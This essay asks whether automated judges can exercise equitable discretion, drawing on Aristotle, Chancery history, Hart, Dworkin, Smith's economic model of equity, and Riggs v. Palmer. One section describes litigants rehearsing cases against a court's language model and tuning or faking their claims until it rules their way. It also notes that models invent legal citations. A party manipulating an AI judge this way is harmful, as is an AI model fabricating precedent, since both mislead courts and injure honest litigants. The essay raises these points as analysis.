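# Can automated judges exercise equitable discretion when law and precedent give no answer?

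## What equitable discretion is and what counts as an automated judge

Equitable discretion is a judge's authority to do justice in a particular case when the general law would give an unjust result or no result. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about it since antiquity. Software can now predict the outcomes of lawsuits and draft judgments, which raises the question of whether a machine could also exercise this authority.

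In an invented case, a restaurant dismisses a cook and owes her three months' wages. Under the wages statute, she must file her claim at the court registry within thirty days, and the court "shall dismiss" any claim that arrives later. A flood closes the registry on the thirtieth day, so she files when it reopens the next morning. The employer admits the debt but asks the judge to dismiss the claim as late. The statute has no exception for floods, and nobody disputes that the claim was a day late. The judge could dismiss it with regret, or could hold that time does not run while the registry is closed, although the legislature never wrote that. May a judge do this, and would it count as applying the law or changing it?

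### Aristotle's account

The classic account of equity comes from Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle observes that people praise both what is equitable and what is just. If the two differ, it seems that one of them cannot be good, but if both are good, they ought to be the same thing. He resolves this puzzle by dividing justice. Equity is just, but it corrects legal justice, which consists in applying the law as enacted.

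Aristotle argues that legal justice needs correcting because every law uses general terms, and on some matters no general statement is right in every case. A lawgiver who has to legislate anyway writes down what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the lawgiver. When the law gets a case wrong, the right course is to supply what "the legislator himself would have said had he been present", which means adding the exception he failed to foresee.

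Under this test, the judge considers what the legislator would decide if present at the flooded registry. The deadline presumably exists to keep out stale claims and to let employers close their books. A single day's delay threatens neither aim, so the legislator would almost certainly excuse the cook. But the test requires a guess about purposes, and it leaves open whether to imagine the actual legislator, prejudices included, or a reasonable one. In the cook's case both would probably agree. They would disagree if the parliamentary record showed that the members chose a short deadline because they wanted few claims to succeed.

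Equity in this sense is narrower than kindness. Aristotle ranks it above legal justice but not above justice as such, because it corrects only errors that come from the law's generality. A judge who excused the cook because restaurant owners are rich would not be exercising equity. Aristotle compares the decree, an order made for one occasion, to the lead measuring strip that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. He also treats equity as a trait of character. The equitable person takes less than his share even with the law on his side, so the equitable employer would simply pay.

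Some philosophers would deny courts this power. Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard", and Bentham and Hegel broadly shared his scepticism (Tasioulas 2024, *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*). Lawyers also use "equity" for a related but separate body of law, which the English Court of Chancery built up on top of the common law.

### Rules, standards, precedents and gaps

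A rule's content is fixed before a case arises. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which a driver breaks by going faster, whatever the other circumstances. A standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves the court to settle its content in the case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply because each citizen and court must work out afresh what they require.

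Kaplow distinguishes the timing of a rule from its detail. A rule can be one line long or include pages of exceptions, and if a legislature added a flood exception to the thirty-day limit, the limit would still be a rule. But a rule made in advance is likely to cover some cases that fall outside its purpose and miss others that fall within it.

Courts also make law, through precedent. A precedent is an earlier decision on a disputed point of law that later courts must follow. In common-law countries, they must follow it even if they think it wrong. It binds only where the facts of the two cases are the same in the relevant respects, and deciding which respects are relevant takes judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates this with the case of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing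 snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. The ruling could apply to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that can injure if its maker is careless. A later court has to read the whole judgment to find out which, and sometimes the judgment does not settle it.

Later courts can also "distinguish" a precedent, declining to follow it because of some new fact. Suppose a court has ruled that anyone who receives trust property as a gift through a trustee's wrongful transfer must return it. In the next case, the recipient has used the property as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it, provided its new ruling retains the conditions of the old one, adds another, and would still produce the old result on the old facts. Distinguishing comes close to doing for judge-made law what Aristotle wanted for statutes, and common-law judges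 regard it as routine.

Discretion is authority to choose among outcomes that the law permits, guided by reasons but not dictated by a rule. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart analyzed it in an essay that he wrote for a Harvard discussion group in 1956 and that was first published in 2013. *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* (Shaw, 2013) explains that Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule, so neither a judge who tosses a coin nor a clerk who counts to thirty is exercising it. Hart thought that every legal system needs discretion because lawmakers have imperfect information about the future and an imperfect understanding of their own aims. The flood is an example of the first problem. The second arises because legislators may not have asked themselves how much they value certainty for employers against wages for cooks until a case forces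 the choice. Hart thought that discretion does not threaten the rule of law as long as judges decide by rational standards.

A gap is a question that a court must decide but that no statute, precedent or contract term answers. A case is novel when existing rules and precedents do not settle it, either because they leave a gap or because they conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a case legally indeterminate when a court could decide it in more than one way without being wrong, for instance because the opposing arguments have equal legal weight or because nobody can rationally rank them. Hart and the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin long disputed whether such cases exist or whether a good enough judge would always find a right answer.

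### Three tasks that look alike

Discussions of automated judging often fail to distinguish between applying a standard, correcting a rule and deciding a case for which no rule exists. Aristotle's chapter makes these tasks easy to confuse. In one English translation, the troublesome case is "not covered by" the general statement, which sounds like a gap. In another, it is "an exception to this rule", which sounds as if a rule covers the case but gets it wrong. Small changes to the cook's story show how the three tasks differ.

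Suppose the statute requires a claim "within a reasonable time". A judge who finds thirty-one days reasonable, given the flood, is applying a standard, as the legislature asked. Under the thirty-day limit, the same judge would have to correct a rule to allow the claim. The words plainly cover the case, so the judge must justify departing from them as well as the result. Suppose instead that the cook dies on the tenth day, and neither the statute nor any precedent settles whether her daughter may claim in her place. The judge then has no text to correct but still has to decide, because refusing to rule would leave the employer with the money.

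Skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at another. A program might agree with experienced judges about reasonable time in nineteen disputes out of twenty and still be unable to notice when a fixed deadline produces an unfair result. Another program might make an exception for every claimant with a sympathetic story. It would decide the cook's case correctly but undermine the deadline for everyone else.

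### Three kinds of automated judge

An automated judge is a software system that produces the decision in a dispute, whether or not a person must approve it. This definition is based on what the system produces because one based on its inner workings could settle in advance whether it can exercise discretion. Tasioulas, for example, describes algorithms as mechanical procedures that run in a finite number of steps without any need for judgment, discretion or creativity. If that description were enough to settle the question, no program could exercise discretion, however good its decisions.

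The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas discusses, would instead judge a program by its results. He would in principle let it replace judges if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas distinguishes complying with a rule, which means being guided by it, from conforming to it, which means only that the decision matches the rule. Such a panel could not easily tell the two apart. Volokh is content with conformity, but that seems easier to accept for a filing deadline than for discretion, since Hart defined discretion by how a decision is reached.

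In a system of **hand-written rules**, programmers translate the law into conditions and consequences, such as dismissing a claim if it arrives after day thirty. The program then does the same thing every time, and anyone who can read the code can see why. In 2017 the British government proposed "automatic online conviction" with a standard statutory penalty, though Sourdin (2018), in *Judge v Robot?*, reported that the legislation for it had stalled. Programmers exercise discretion before any case arrives, when they decide how many days count as "reasonable" or which exceptions to include. Once the system is running, it has no discretion unless the programmers included an instruction to pass unusual cases to a person.

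Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, described in a 2019 lecture a common fear that AI cannot soften the rigid application of law to avoid injustice. The fear clearly applies to systems that follow hand-written rules, but less obviously to systems that learn from examples. The legal writer Richard Susskind, whom Tasioulas cites on this point, thinks the output of such systems may well appear creative.

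A program that uses **statistical prediction** compares the new case with a large set of decided ones and estimates how a court would rule, without anyone having to write out the rule. Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, imagine a cyclist who is injured when she swerves to avoid a speeding car and sues the delivery company that the driver worked for. The company is liable only if he was an employee rather than an independent contractor. Canadian courts decide that from the whole relationship, including how much control the company had, whose car he drove and who bore the risk of loss. The program gives an 80 per cent likelihood that he was an employee. On that estimate, if a hundred such cases came to court, judges would find employment in about eighty.

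Casey and Niblett stress that there is no correct answer behind this figure, unlike when software estimates whose number plate appears in a grainy photograph. The other twenty cases may reflect judges who lean towards defendants, or circumstances that the program does not record. A court that relied on the figure would essentially be repeating what earlier judges did.

Someone must still decide how an 80 per cent chance of liability becomes a yes or a no, and that decision involves discretion. Casey and Niblett argue that finding liability whenever the figure passes 50 per cent would change the law. Today, two parties who agree that a million-dollar claim has an 80 per cent chance of success would settle for around $800,000. Under the 50 per cent cut-off, the same claim would be worth close to the full million, and a plaintiff with a 20 per cent chance would have no bargaining power. Designers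 also exercise a kind of discretion earlier, when they choose which past cases and which facts the program will use.

A system of this kind can reproduce past judges' equitable decisions. If those judges excused claimants whom a flood or a strike had kept from the registry, and the data record this, the program may well predict that the cook will be excused. If hers is the first such case, the program can only treat her claim as one filed a day late, and such claims lose. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a survey of AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, identifies this as a general limit of predictive systems, which struggle with situations outside established patterns.

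A **language model**, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers in text. Given the statute and the cook's account, it generates a new judgment piece by piece, using probabilities learned in training. It can take the flood into account even if nobody listed floods in advance. It can also produce an argument about what the deadline is for, and a court could ask it Aristotle's question about the absent legislator. Discretion could therefore enter both through the model's output and through the people who instruct it, since a model told to apply the statute strictly may produce a different judgment from one told to avoid injustice.

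This flexibility has drawbacks. Ferrari and colleagues point out that identical prompts may yield different results, because the model samples from a range of likely continuations. A court that ran the cook's case twice might get a dismissal and then a hearing, each with plausible reasons. If only the sampling explains the difference, Hart would have had to call it whim. Language models also sometimes generate plausible but false legal content, including citations to cases that do not exist. In a novel case, an invented precedent is worse than an ordinary mistake because it hides the gap in the law that the judge ought to be thinking about.

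### Deciding and advising

Tasioulas limits his argument to tools that replace judges by giving legally binding decisions, excluding those that only assist. Sourdin similarly divides court technology into tools that support the people involved, tools that replace tasks they used to do, and tools that change the form of justice. Her example of an advisory system is Expertius, which advised Mexican judges and clerks on whether a plaintiff was eligible for a pension. Such a system leaves the discretion with the judge, who can consider something the program did not.

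The distinction is harder to draw when the program drafts the whole decision and a person only approves it. Such a system counts as an automated judge, and how much discretion the person keeps depends on whether they have the time and inclination to disagree. Ferrari and colleagues report that each Brazilian judge closes over 2,000 cases a year on average, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour per ruling, even if the judge spends no time on procedural motions.

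## Equity as the correction of rules, and whether it can be encoded

For several centuries, England had courts that applied the common law and another court that corrected the results. By the early fourteenth century, people who could not get justice from the common-law courts were petitioning the Lord Chancellor, the "keeper of the king's conscience", and his office, the Chancery, was turning into a court. The Chancellor could not change the common law. He could only give orders to individuals and hold them in contempt if they disobeyed. Henry Smith's *Equity as Meta-Law* (2021) gives the example of a debtor who paid his debt but never had it formally cancelled. The creditor had promised not to sue, but the common law still allowed him to. The Chancellor left the rule about cancellation in place and ordered the creditor not to take advantage of it.

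The common-law judge Edward Coke fought this practice in the early seventeenth century. Lord Chancellor Ellesmere defended it in 1615, in the Earl of Oxford's Case, arguing much as Aristotle had that people's actions are "so divers and infinite" that no general law can fit them all. The Chancery won, but its judges then grew more cautious and began to follow their own precedents. Critics still complained that equity depended on who was Chancellor. John Selden compared this to measuring by the length of the Chancellor's foot. New York began merging law and equity in 1848 and England followed in the 1870s, so the same judges now apply both.

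### Smith's theory of equity as law about law

Smith, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the merger of law and equity hid something useful. He calls equity "meta-law", or law about law, and compares it to a temperature-control unit, which reads and adjusts a machine's temperature while the rest of the machine runs without reference to the unit. A judge in equity starts from the result under ordinary law and asks whether to let a party enforce it, whereas a common-law judge could decide a case without considering equity. The historian F. W. Maitland similarly wrote that English law without equity would have been unjust in places, but equity without the common law would have been "a castle in the air".

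On this view, each level makes the other work better. Legislators can keep the cook's thirty-day deadline short and clear because a judge can deal separately with the rare case in which it produces an unfair result. The judge can examine that case closely because there are few like it. Smith thinks that American courts lost this advantage when they replaced the two levels with single tests that weigh many factors at once. Such a test either lets clever parties work around the listed factors or leaves everyone unsure how it will apply to them.

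Smith's main example of a problem that general rules handle badly is opportunism, which he defines as harmful conduct that lawmakers cannot define, detect and deter in advance at a reasonable cost. Such conduct is often technically legal. In a 1705 case, an heir relied on a technicality that would have kept a widow from her share of the estate for ninety-nine years, and the Chancellor stopped him. Smith's earlier paper, *Equity as Second-Order Law* (2015), describes opportunists as "entrepreneurs in doing bad". If a legislature publishes a precise list of forbidden tricks, opportunists can work out which ones are still legal.

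Rights can also conflict without anybody cheating. A factory owner may run a factory and a neighbour may enjoy her garden, but smoke from the factory can spoil the garden. If newcomers could never sue, the factory owner would acquire a right to pollute simply by being first, but if they always could, someone could buy a nearly worthless plot next door in order to threaten the factory with closure. Smith thinks courts should presume that a newcomer can sue, but refuse an injunction (a court order to stop the activity) to someone who bought the land to gain leverage.

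Other disputes have so many connected parts that no part has a right answer on its own. Smith borrows an example from the legal theorist Lon Fuller, in which a will leaves a collection of paintings to two museums without specifying which museum gets which paintings. The value of each painting to a museum depends on which others it receives, so a judge cannot assign them one at a time.

If judges could step in whenever a result seemed unfair, few contracts or titles would be safe. Smith therefore distinguishes the field in which equity may operate, traditionally fraud, accident and mistake, from the triggers for using it. The triggers he discusses are breach of a clear custom, bad faith, and hardship out of all proportion to the right at stake. Suppose a new building crosses the boundary by a few inches. Courts will normally order the owner to remove it, but they may refuse if demolition would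 cost him vastly more than it would benefit the neighbour. He loses that protection if he knew where the line was when he built. Neither hardship nor bad faith decides the case alone, and how they combine depends on the type of dispute.

Judges also restrain themselves through maxims, short sayings such as "equity follows the law" that lawyers have collected since at least the eighteenth century. In a South Carolina case, landowners had sold their land under threat of compulsory purchase. The public authority then abandoned its project, and the owners wanted to buy the land back at the same price. The statute already specified the remedies for an abandoned project, so the court could not add another, even if the authority had behaved badly. Many lawyers dismiss the maxims as vague and contradictory. Smith replies that they make poor rules because they were meant instead to guide a judge who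 has already found a reason to question the ordinary result.

### Clean hands in an actual case

Another maxim is that whoever comes into equity must come with clean hands. A federal appeals court applied it in 1920 in *Carmen v. Fox Film Corp.* Carmen, who was near the age of majority, had repudiated one contract and made another. She asked for an injunction to stop the film company from interfering with the new one.

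Carmen had no legal obligation under the contract she had repudiated, so a court applying only ordinary law would have found for her. But an injunction is an equitable remedy, and by asking for one she invited the court to consider her conduct. The court had to decide whether she had used a protection for young people to get out of a bargain she no longer liked.

The misconduct also had to be connected to the request. Under the clean hands doctrine, even a notorious liar can get an injunction if he was honest in the transaction before the court. Carmen's repudiation met this requirement because it had cleared the way for the contract she wanted the court to protect. Her misconduct was a complete bar, so the court refused the injunction without weighing her fault against the company's. She lost only this additional remedy and kept all her legal rights. The court did not revive the old contract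 or make her pay damages for breaking it.

A judge can misuse the clean hands doctrine too, so there is a check on it as well. In a 1928 Hawaiian case, a petitioner asked a court to cancel a deed, and the other side pointed to a falsehood by the petitioner. Smith cites the case for the principle that a minor falsehood should not block relief if denying relief would be unjust overall, which he sees as equity applied to equity.

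A programmer could turn most of these steps into yes-or-no questions. Is the remedy equitable? Did the claimant misbehave? Did the misbehaviour concern this transaction? Would refusing relief be worse than granting it? The order of the questions is easy to encode, but the second and fourth are hard to answer because nobody can list every form of misbehaviour or every way a refusal might be unjust.

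### The safety-valve model

Ayotte, Friedman and Smith (2023), in *A Safety Valve Model of Equity as Anti-opportunism*, use an economic model to study when a court should correct a contract after the fact. In their 2013 draft, a homeowner wants a good countertop from a builder. She can specify granite from a particular manufacturer, but she cannot describe every equally good substitute. The builder can usually get the granite, but occasionally he cannot, and a substitute is then the sensible choice even though it breaches the contract.

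The parties first agree on a price and damages for breach. The builder then finds out whether the granite is available and decides what to install. The homeowner sees the result and decides whether to sue. An ordinary homeowner can tell whether she likes her kitchen, but she would have to spend money to find out exactly what the builder used.

Suppose, for example, that granite or a good substitute costs the builder $10,000, granite is unavailable in 10 per cent of cases, an investigation costs $2,000, and damages are $12,000. A satisfied homeowner will not investigate, because she would spend $2,000 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $12,000. A homeowner with a bad countertop will investigate and sue. The builder therefore installs a good substitute when he can't get granite, because the $10,000 it costs is less than the $12,000 he would owe in damages. The contract is imperfect, but everyone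 behaves as if it required a good countertop.

Now suppose that a fifth of homeowners are opportunists, who know the contract by heart and can spot a substitute for free. They sue over every substitute, however good. When the granite is unavailable, a builder who installs a good substitute spends $10,000 and also faces a 20 per cent chance of paying $12,000, for an expected total of $12,400. It is cheaper to install something useless and pay everybody $12,000. To restore his incentive, the damages D must satisfy

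D ≥ z / (1 − q),

where z is the cost of a good countertop and q is the share of opportunists. Here that means at least $12,500.

If the parties raise damages to $13,000, the builder has to charge everyone $260 more to cover the lawsuits. An opportunist gets back $1,300 on average, so he in effect pays about $8,960 for a countertop that costs an ordinary homeowner $10,260. If opportunists make up more than half of the buyers, no level of damages works, because any amount high enough to keep the builder honest would also make it worthwhile for satisfied homeowners to investigate and sue.

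A court could solve the problem by refusing damages whenever the substitute was good, but Ayotte and colleagues add a second kind of opportunist, a builder who can make bad work look good to a judge. If faking costs $4,000 and the court always excuses work that looks good, he collects $10,000 and keeps $6,000. In this version of the model, where dishonest builders are plentiful, unlimited equity destroys the market because homeowners learn that they can neither trust the work nor recover damages, and they stop paying for quality.

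The solution is to excuse the builder only when the homeowner also appears to be an opportunist. Suppose that the court identifies homeowners correctly 80 per cent of the time. The dishonest builder now usually pays, because most of his victims are ordinary people and look it. Damages keep him out of the market if

D ≥ (z − f) / [(1 − q)s + (1 − p)q(1 − s)],

where f is the cost of faking, s is the court's accuracy and p is the chance that the granite is unavailable. With these figures, anything above about $8,900 is enough. The original $12,000 works again: an honest builder can break even at $10,048, while at that price a dishonest one would lose about $2,100 per job.

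In the model, the parties cannot protect themselves better in advance than a judge can afterwards, because no contract can describe all the acceptable substitutes. Many contract theorists would argue that they can. If a contract could describe every acceptable substitute, a better clause would protect the parties without the risk of judicial error. Ayotte and colleagues doubt that more detail would help against opportunists in general. They quote the economist Scott Masten, who compared contracting with such people to "trying to pick up mercury", since every new provision gives them something else to dispute.

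Simulations in the draft support the conjecture that courts should use equity more when contracts leave more out, when opportunistic buyers are common, and when judges are good at recognising them, but less when many sellers are ready to abuse the defence. The simulations vary one factor at a time around chosen values, so they illustrate the trade-off but cannot show how often real courts should intervene.

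The algebra requires a judge, human or automated, that can recognise a good substitute nobody described in advance and can tell an honest complaint from an opportunistic one more often than not.

### The argument against encoding

Many people think that a program could never meet that requirement. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Rules are general.
2. Some of the cases that fall under a rule are ones that its makers did not foresee.
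3. So nobody can list all the exceptions beforehand.
4. A program applies only what somebody specified beforehand.
5. So a program cannot do equity.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Robert Chambers, who lectured on law at Oxford from 1767, explained the second by pointing out that people keep forming new schemes, which create new relations among them, and no legislator can foresee all the ways in which these will combine. In the case of the flooded registry, a legislator might think of floods but not of a flood during a strike in a district that had just moved half its filings online.

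The third premise is true, but it still allows a good deal of encoding. Smith points out that equity often solves a problem and then hands it over to ordinary law. Equity once handled cases where someone was tricked about the circumstances of a deal, as opposed to the nature of the document she was signing. As the trick became familiar, the common law developed its own rules against it. Programmers could encode such settled exceptions today. But the list would never be complete, and an incomplete list may do little to stop opportunists, since, as Smith observes, plugging nine holes out of ten is sometimes no better than plugging none.

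The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is ambiguous. It could mean that somebody must specify the procedure, or that somebody must specify the answer. The designers of a pocket calculator, for example, specified how to add, but they never listed the sum of the two numbers a user types in. If the premise is about procedures, it is true of all software, but the conclusion does not follow, because a procedure might produce exceptions that nobody listed. The conclusion does follow if the premise is about answers, but then the premise is false of many programs. To defend it, one would have to show that finding a just exception, unlike addition, is beyond any procedure.

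#### Rules with ranked exceptions

Defeasible logic is a formal method for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. In ordinary logic, "all birds eat worms" and "penguins do not eat worms" contradict each other if any penguin exists. In defeasible logic, a programmer can label the two rules and declare that the penguin rule overrides the bird rule. The system then concludes that a sparrow eats worms, but does not conclude that a penguin does. *LOGicalThought* (2025), which combines such logic with language models, uses a similar example.

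Legal versions of defeasible logic add obligations, permissions and prohibitions. As *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) explains, the system ranks some rules above others. Before it accepts a conclusion, it checks whether it can rebut every rule that supports the opposite conclusion.

The cook's case might need three rules. The first dismisses a claim filed after day thirty. The second, which ranks higher, allows the claim if the registry was closed on the last day. The third ranks higher still and dismisses the claim if the claimant could have filed online. If the program is given only the date, it dismisses the cook's claim. If the flood is added to the input, it withdraws that conclusion and allows the claim. If the input also includes the fact that online filing was working, it dismisses the claim again. A legislature could add a fourth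 rule without rewriting the others.

This refutes the cruder form of premise 4, on which a program must apply the main rule in every case. It also resembles Smith's two levels, since one rule acts on the result of another. But somebody had to write the exception for closed registries, and none of the three rules would help the cook if she had spent day thirty unconscious in hospital.

The programmer could add a catch-all rule against dismissing a claim when dismissal would defeat the purpose of the deadline. Defeasible logic can represent this rule as easily as the others, and so can represent equity's place in the law. But someone still has to tell the program whether dismissal would defeat that purpose, which is the equitable judgment that the judge was supposed to make.

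#### Language models

When a court describes the cook in hospital, a language model can suggest that the deadline in the wages statute should not run against someone who was unable to act, even though nobody has given it a list of exceptions. Premise 4 is therefore false of language models if it means that a person must have specified each exception.

A defender of the premise might say that the exceptions were already in the training text. This is partly true, since the idea of excusing people who could not act is very old, and a model that applies it to hospitals has not invented it. But judges also learn equity from earlier cases and ordinary moral life, so if drawing on that material disqualifies the model, it disqualifies Ellesmere too. The objection would be stronger if models could repeat familiar excuses but failed whenever a case combined circumstances in a new way. Whether particular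 models fail in this way is an empirical question, and the five-step argument gives no reason to believe that they do.

Models can nevertheless do badly at some tasks that older programs handle well. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading language models break down on chains of exceptions, in which a rule holds unless a second rule applies, and a third can override the second. Defeasible logic was designed for this pattern. In the cook's case, a model with this weakness might account for the flood but not for the effect of online filing. Such a mistake would be dangerous in equity, where the answer often depends on an exception to an exception, as it did for the petitioner with the minor falsehood.

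The two methods have partly opposite faults, so researchers are combining them. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* tests how well language models translate legal texts into defeasible logic, while the system in *Confidently Wrong* turns chains of exceptions into constraints for a separate program to check. In a court, a model could propose that illness should suspend a time limit, and the logic could then determine what follows from that exception. This would prevent some errors of reasoning but would not show that the exception was just, because the same logic would also work with an absurd one.

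The argument against encoding therefore shows that equity cannot be reduced to a fixed list of rules, but it does not prove that equity cannot be encoded at all. Only experiments can settle whether a given model makes exceptions in the right cases.

### Gaming a judge that parties can rehearse with

Even a program that judges well at first might decide cases less well once in use, because the people it judges will adapt. If the employer had access to the same model as the court, he could submit the cook's case a thousand times before the hearing, each time with a different account of why the deadline mattered to him. If he found that the model tends to dismiss late claims when the employer mentions having closed his books and hired a replacement, he could close his books before the hearing or falsely claim that he had.

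Smith worries about the same behaviour in human courts, where evaders exploit their knowledge of where a bright line runs. He compares equity to adversarial machine learning, the study of attempts to fool AI systems, because equity also has to cope with deliberate deception. Research in that field has found that small changes to an input can mislead many AI systems. Smith's point is about equity, but the comparison suggests that an automated judge would face parties who exploit the software as well as parties who exploit the law.

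In the safety-valve model, rehearsal would make faking cheaper and the court less accurate. Suppose the dishonest builder can now produce a convincing story for $1,000 instead of $4,000, and the court identifies homeowners correctly only 55 per cent of the time. With damages still at $12,000, he would go from losing about $2,100 on each job to gaining about $2,700. Damages above roughly $17,300 would deter him again, but the court would have to notice that its accuracy had fallen, which is difficult when successful fakes look like honest cases.

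Lawyers already study judges and rehearse their arguments, but they cannot try a thousand versions on the judge who will hear the case and see how she decides each one. A court using an automated judge could restore some of that uncertainty by keeping the model secret or by choosing among several models at random. However, secrecy would make it harder for losing parties to challenge the system, and random choice could give two cooks in identical situations different results for no reason that either could accept.

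A better reply is that predictability harms equity only when people can satisfy the test without behaving well. Smith thinks that honest people and opportunists should get the same message from equity, that courts will not reward sharp practice. If the employer had learned from his rehearsals that he would lose unless he dealt fairly with the cook, he would have had to become a better employer to win. This favours triggers that are hard to fake. Flood records and bank transfers are harder to fake than a sympathetic paragraph, and an automated judge could give little weight to claims without such evidence. This would disadvantage honest people with poor records, who might well include a cook paid in cash.

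The court could also keep changing its responses. Smith describes equity as a moving frontier, on which judges deal with a new trick, turn the solution into a rule and wait for the next trick. Engineers could similarly study suspicious cases and retrain the model, although each update might change its decisions in unrelated cases. Or the program could apply the ordinary rule and send every case that sets off a trigger to a human judge, on whom nobody has practised. The employer could still practise on the triggers, however, and learn to keep the cook's case from reaching that judge.

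## Cases the law does not settle, and whether they have a right answer

Equity corrects a rule that covers the case, but no rule covers the dead cook's daughter, who wants to claim her mother's wages. Legal philosophers disagree about whether a judge who rules on such a claim finds an answer already in the law or makes new law. If the law already contains an answer, a program that decides the case can get it wrong. Otherwise, the program could stay within the law whichever way it ruled, and the harder question would be who gave it the power to choose.

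### Hart's settled core and unsettled margin

Hart set out his position most fully in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles and roller skates share only some of a car's features, and no convention among English speakers settles whether the word covers them. Hart calls this feature of rules "open texture". Guides to interpretation reduce it but cannot remove it, because they are also written in general words that need interpreting.

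Hart thinks a legislature should not want to cure the problem with a longer definition. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to the park. The people who made the rule had decided that quiet mattered more than the convenience of motorists, but they had never considered whether it mattered more than a child's fun. Whoever decides the case must choose between quiet and the child's fun, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite. A definition that covered everything with wheels and a motor would also have settled the case, but "in the dark", as Hart puts it, because nobody had considered the question.

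Precedents leave courts similar discretion. A later court can narrow an earlier ruling by distinguishing it, or widen it by dropping a restriction that no statute or precedent requires. Hart regards both as a kind of legislation, and he thinks nobody could list every difference that might justify distinguishing a case.

Hart thought that law is mostly certain. Lawyers rarely doubt what a precedent stands for, and most people follow most rules without asking an official. He argued that a rule that ends with the word "unless" is still a rule, against sceptics who thought that open-ended exceptions make rules an illusion. For example, a man may break a promise to visit a friend because someone else is dangerously ill, but he still has a duty to keep his promises. Judges make law only at the margin, much as an agency does when a legislature delegates power to it. The judge in the daughter's case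 could hold that wage claims pass to children, but could not rewrite the law of inheritance.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller objected that Hart had based a theory of judging on a theory about the meaning of words. In Fuller's best-known counterexample, local patriots want to mount a truck used in the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park excludes it. If Fuller is right, a judge has to consider a rule's purpose even in core cases, where its words clearly apply.

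### Dworkin's chain of judges

Dworkin (1967) argued in *The Model of Rules* that the law includes principles as well as rules, so the law still binds judges when no rule settles a case. A rule, such as one requiring two witnesses for a will, either decides a case or has no bearing on it. A principle, such as that nobody should profit from his own wrong, counts in favour of a result but can be outweighed by another principle and still be law.

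A judge then needs a way to tell which principles belong to the law. Dworkin (1982), in *Natural Law Revisited*, considers a careless driver who runs someone down while a relative is watching. The relative suffers emotional harm, and no court has yet decided whether she can sue. The judge looks for the principles that would best justify the community's legal history, and asks whether they include a right to compensation for such harm. If they do, the judge must work out whether all immediate relatives have that right or only those who were close enough to be hit themselves. Real judges do this only for the part of the law that seems relevant, because justifying all of it would take the superhuman powers of Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary judge.

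Dworkin compares judges to novelists who write a book in turns, each adding a chapter that should make the whole novel as good as possible. A writer who receives the opening of *A Christmas Carol* must decide whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or a good man whom society has corrupted. The earlier chapters may rule out one reading. If they allow both, he picks the one that makes the better book, and his choice will probably depend on what he believes about real people.

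Dworkin holds that a judge's reading of past law must fit that law and show it in its best moral light. The requirement of fit means that a judge who cares about consumers cannot find strong consumers' rights in an unbroken line of decisions for the makers of defective products. Dworkin suggests that a judge might set a rough threshold of fit and choose the morally best reading among those that pass. But he warns against applying the threshold rigidly, since a reading that is far better morally may deserve a looser test. A programmer following Dworkin therefore could not compute fit first and use morality only to choose among the readings that pass.

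Honest judges will still disagree. One may think that pedestrians on a fast road should look out for themselves, while another thinks they may expect drivers to obey the speed limit, and each will read the same accident cases accordingly. Dworkin thought that even then there is in principle a right answer, so at least one of them is mistaken. Hart replied that in a hard case different principles support competing analogies. Unless the law also ranks those principles, the judge must still choose between them. Without such a ranking, whether the case has a right answer depends largely on whether there is a true answer about which justification is morally better. Someone who doubts that moral questions have true answers will find it hard to accept Dworkin's view of law.

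### The murdering heir

The two philosophers' standard test case is *Riggs v. Palmer*. In 1880, Francis Palmer made a will that left small legacies to his daughters, Mrs Riggs and Mrs Preston, and almost everything else to his grandson Elmer. *The Letter Of The Law* recounts that Elmer, then sixteen, knew what was in the will and feared that his grandfather would change it. Elmer poisoned him in 1882. Elmer went to prison, and the daughters sued to stop him from inheriting. The will was valid, and New York's statute on wills had no exception for murderers.

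In 1889 the state's highest court ruled against Elmer by five votes to two. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Earl argued first that the legislature had passed its laws for the orderly transfer of property, and that it was "inconceivable" that it meant them to favour a man who killed his ancestor to inherit sooner. This is the question about the absent legislator again, and Earl quoted Aristotle's definition of equity in Latin. He also argued that old maxims of the common law control every statute, among them that nobody may acquire property by his own crime. The Historical Society of the New York Courts, in its account of the case, adds that he relied on an 1886 US Supreme Court decision, which had refused life insurance money to a man who murdered the person insured.

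Judge Gray dissented. The legislature had specified the ways a person could revoke a will, and murder by a beneficiary was not among them. He also thought that taking the estate from Elmer would add a second punishment to the one the criminal law had set.

On Dworkin's reading, the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongdoing was part of New York law before Elmer bought the poison, so he never had a right to the estate. Dworkin acknowledged that the law sometimes lets wrongdoers profit. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough can gain a right to cross it. A principle can survive such exceptions because it counts in favour of a decision without dictating it. The court therefore had to show that the principle outweighed the reasons for enforcing the will as written. If the principle did outweigh them, Gray was mistaken about New York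 law.

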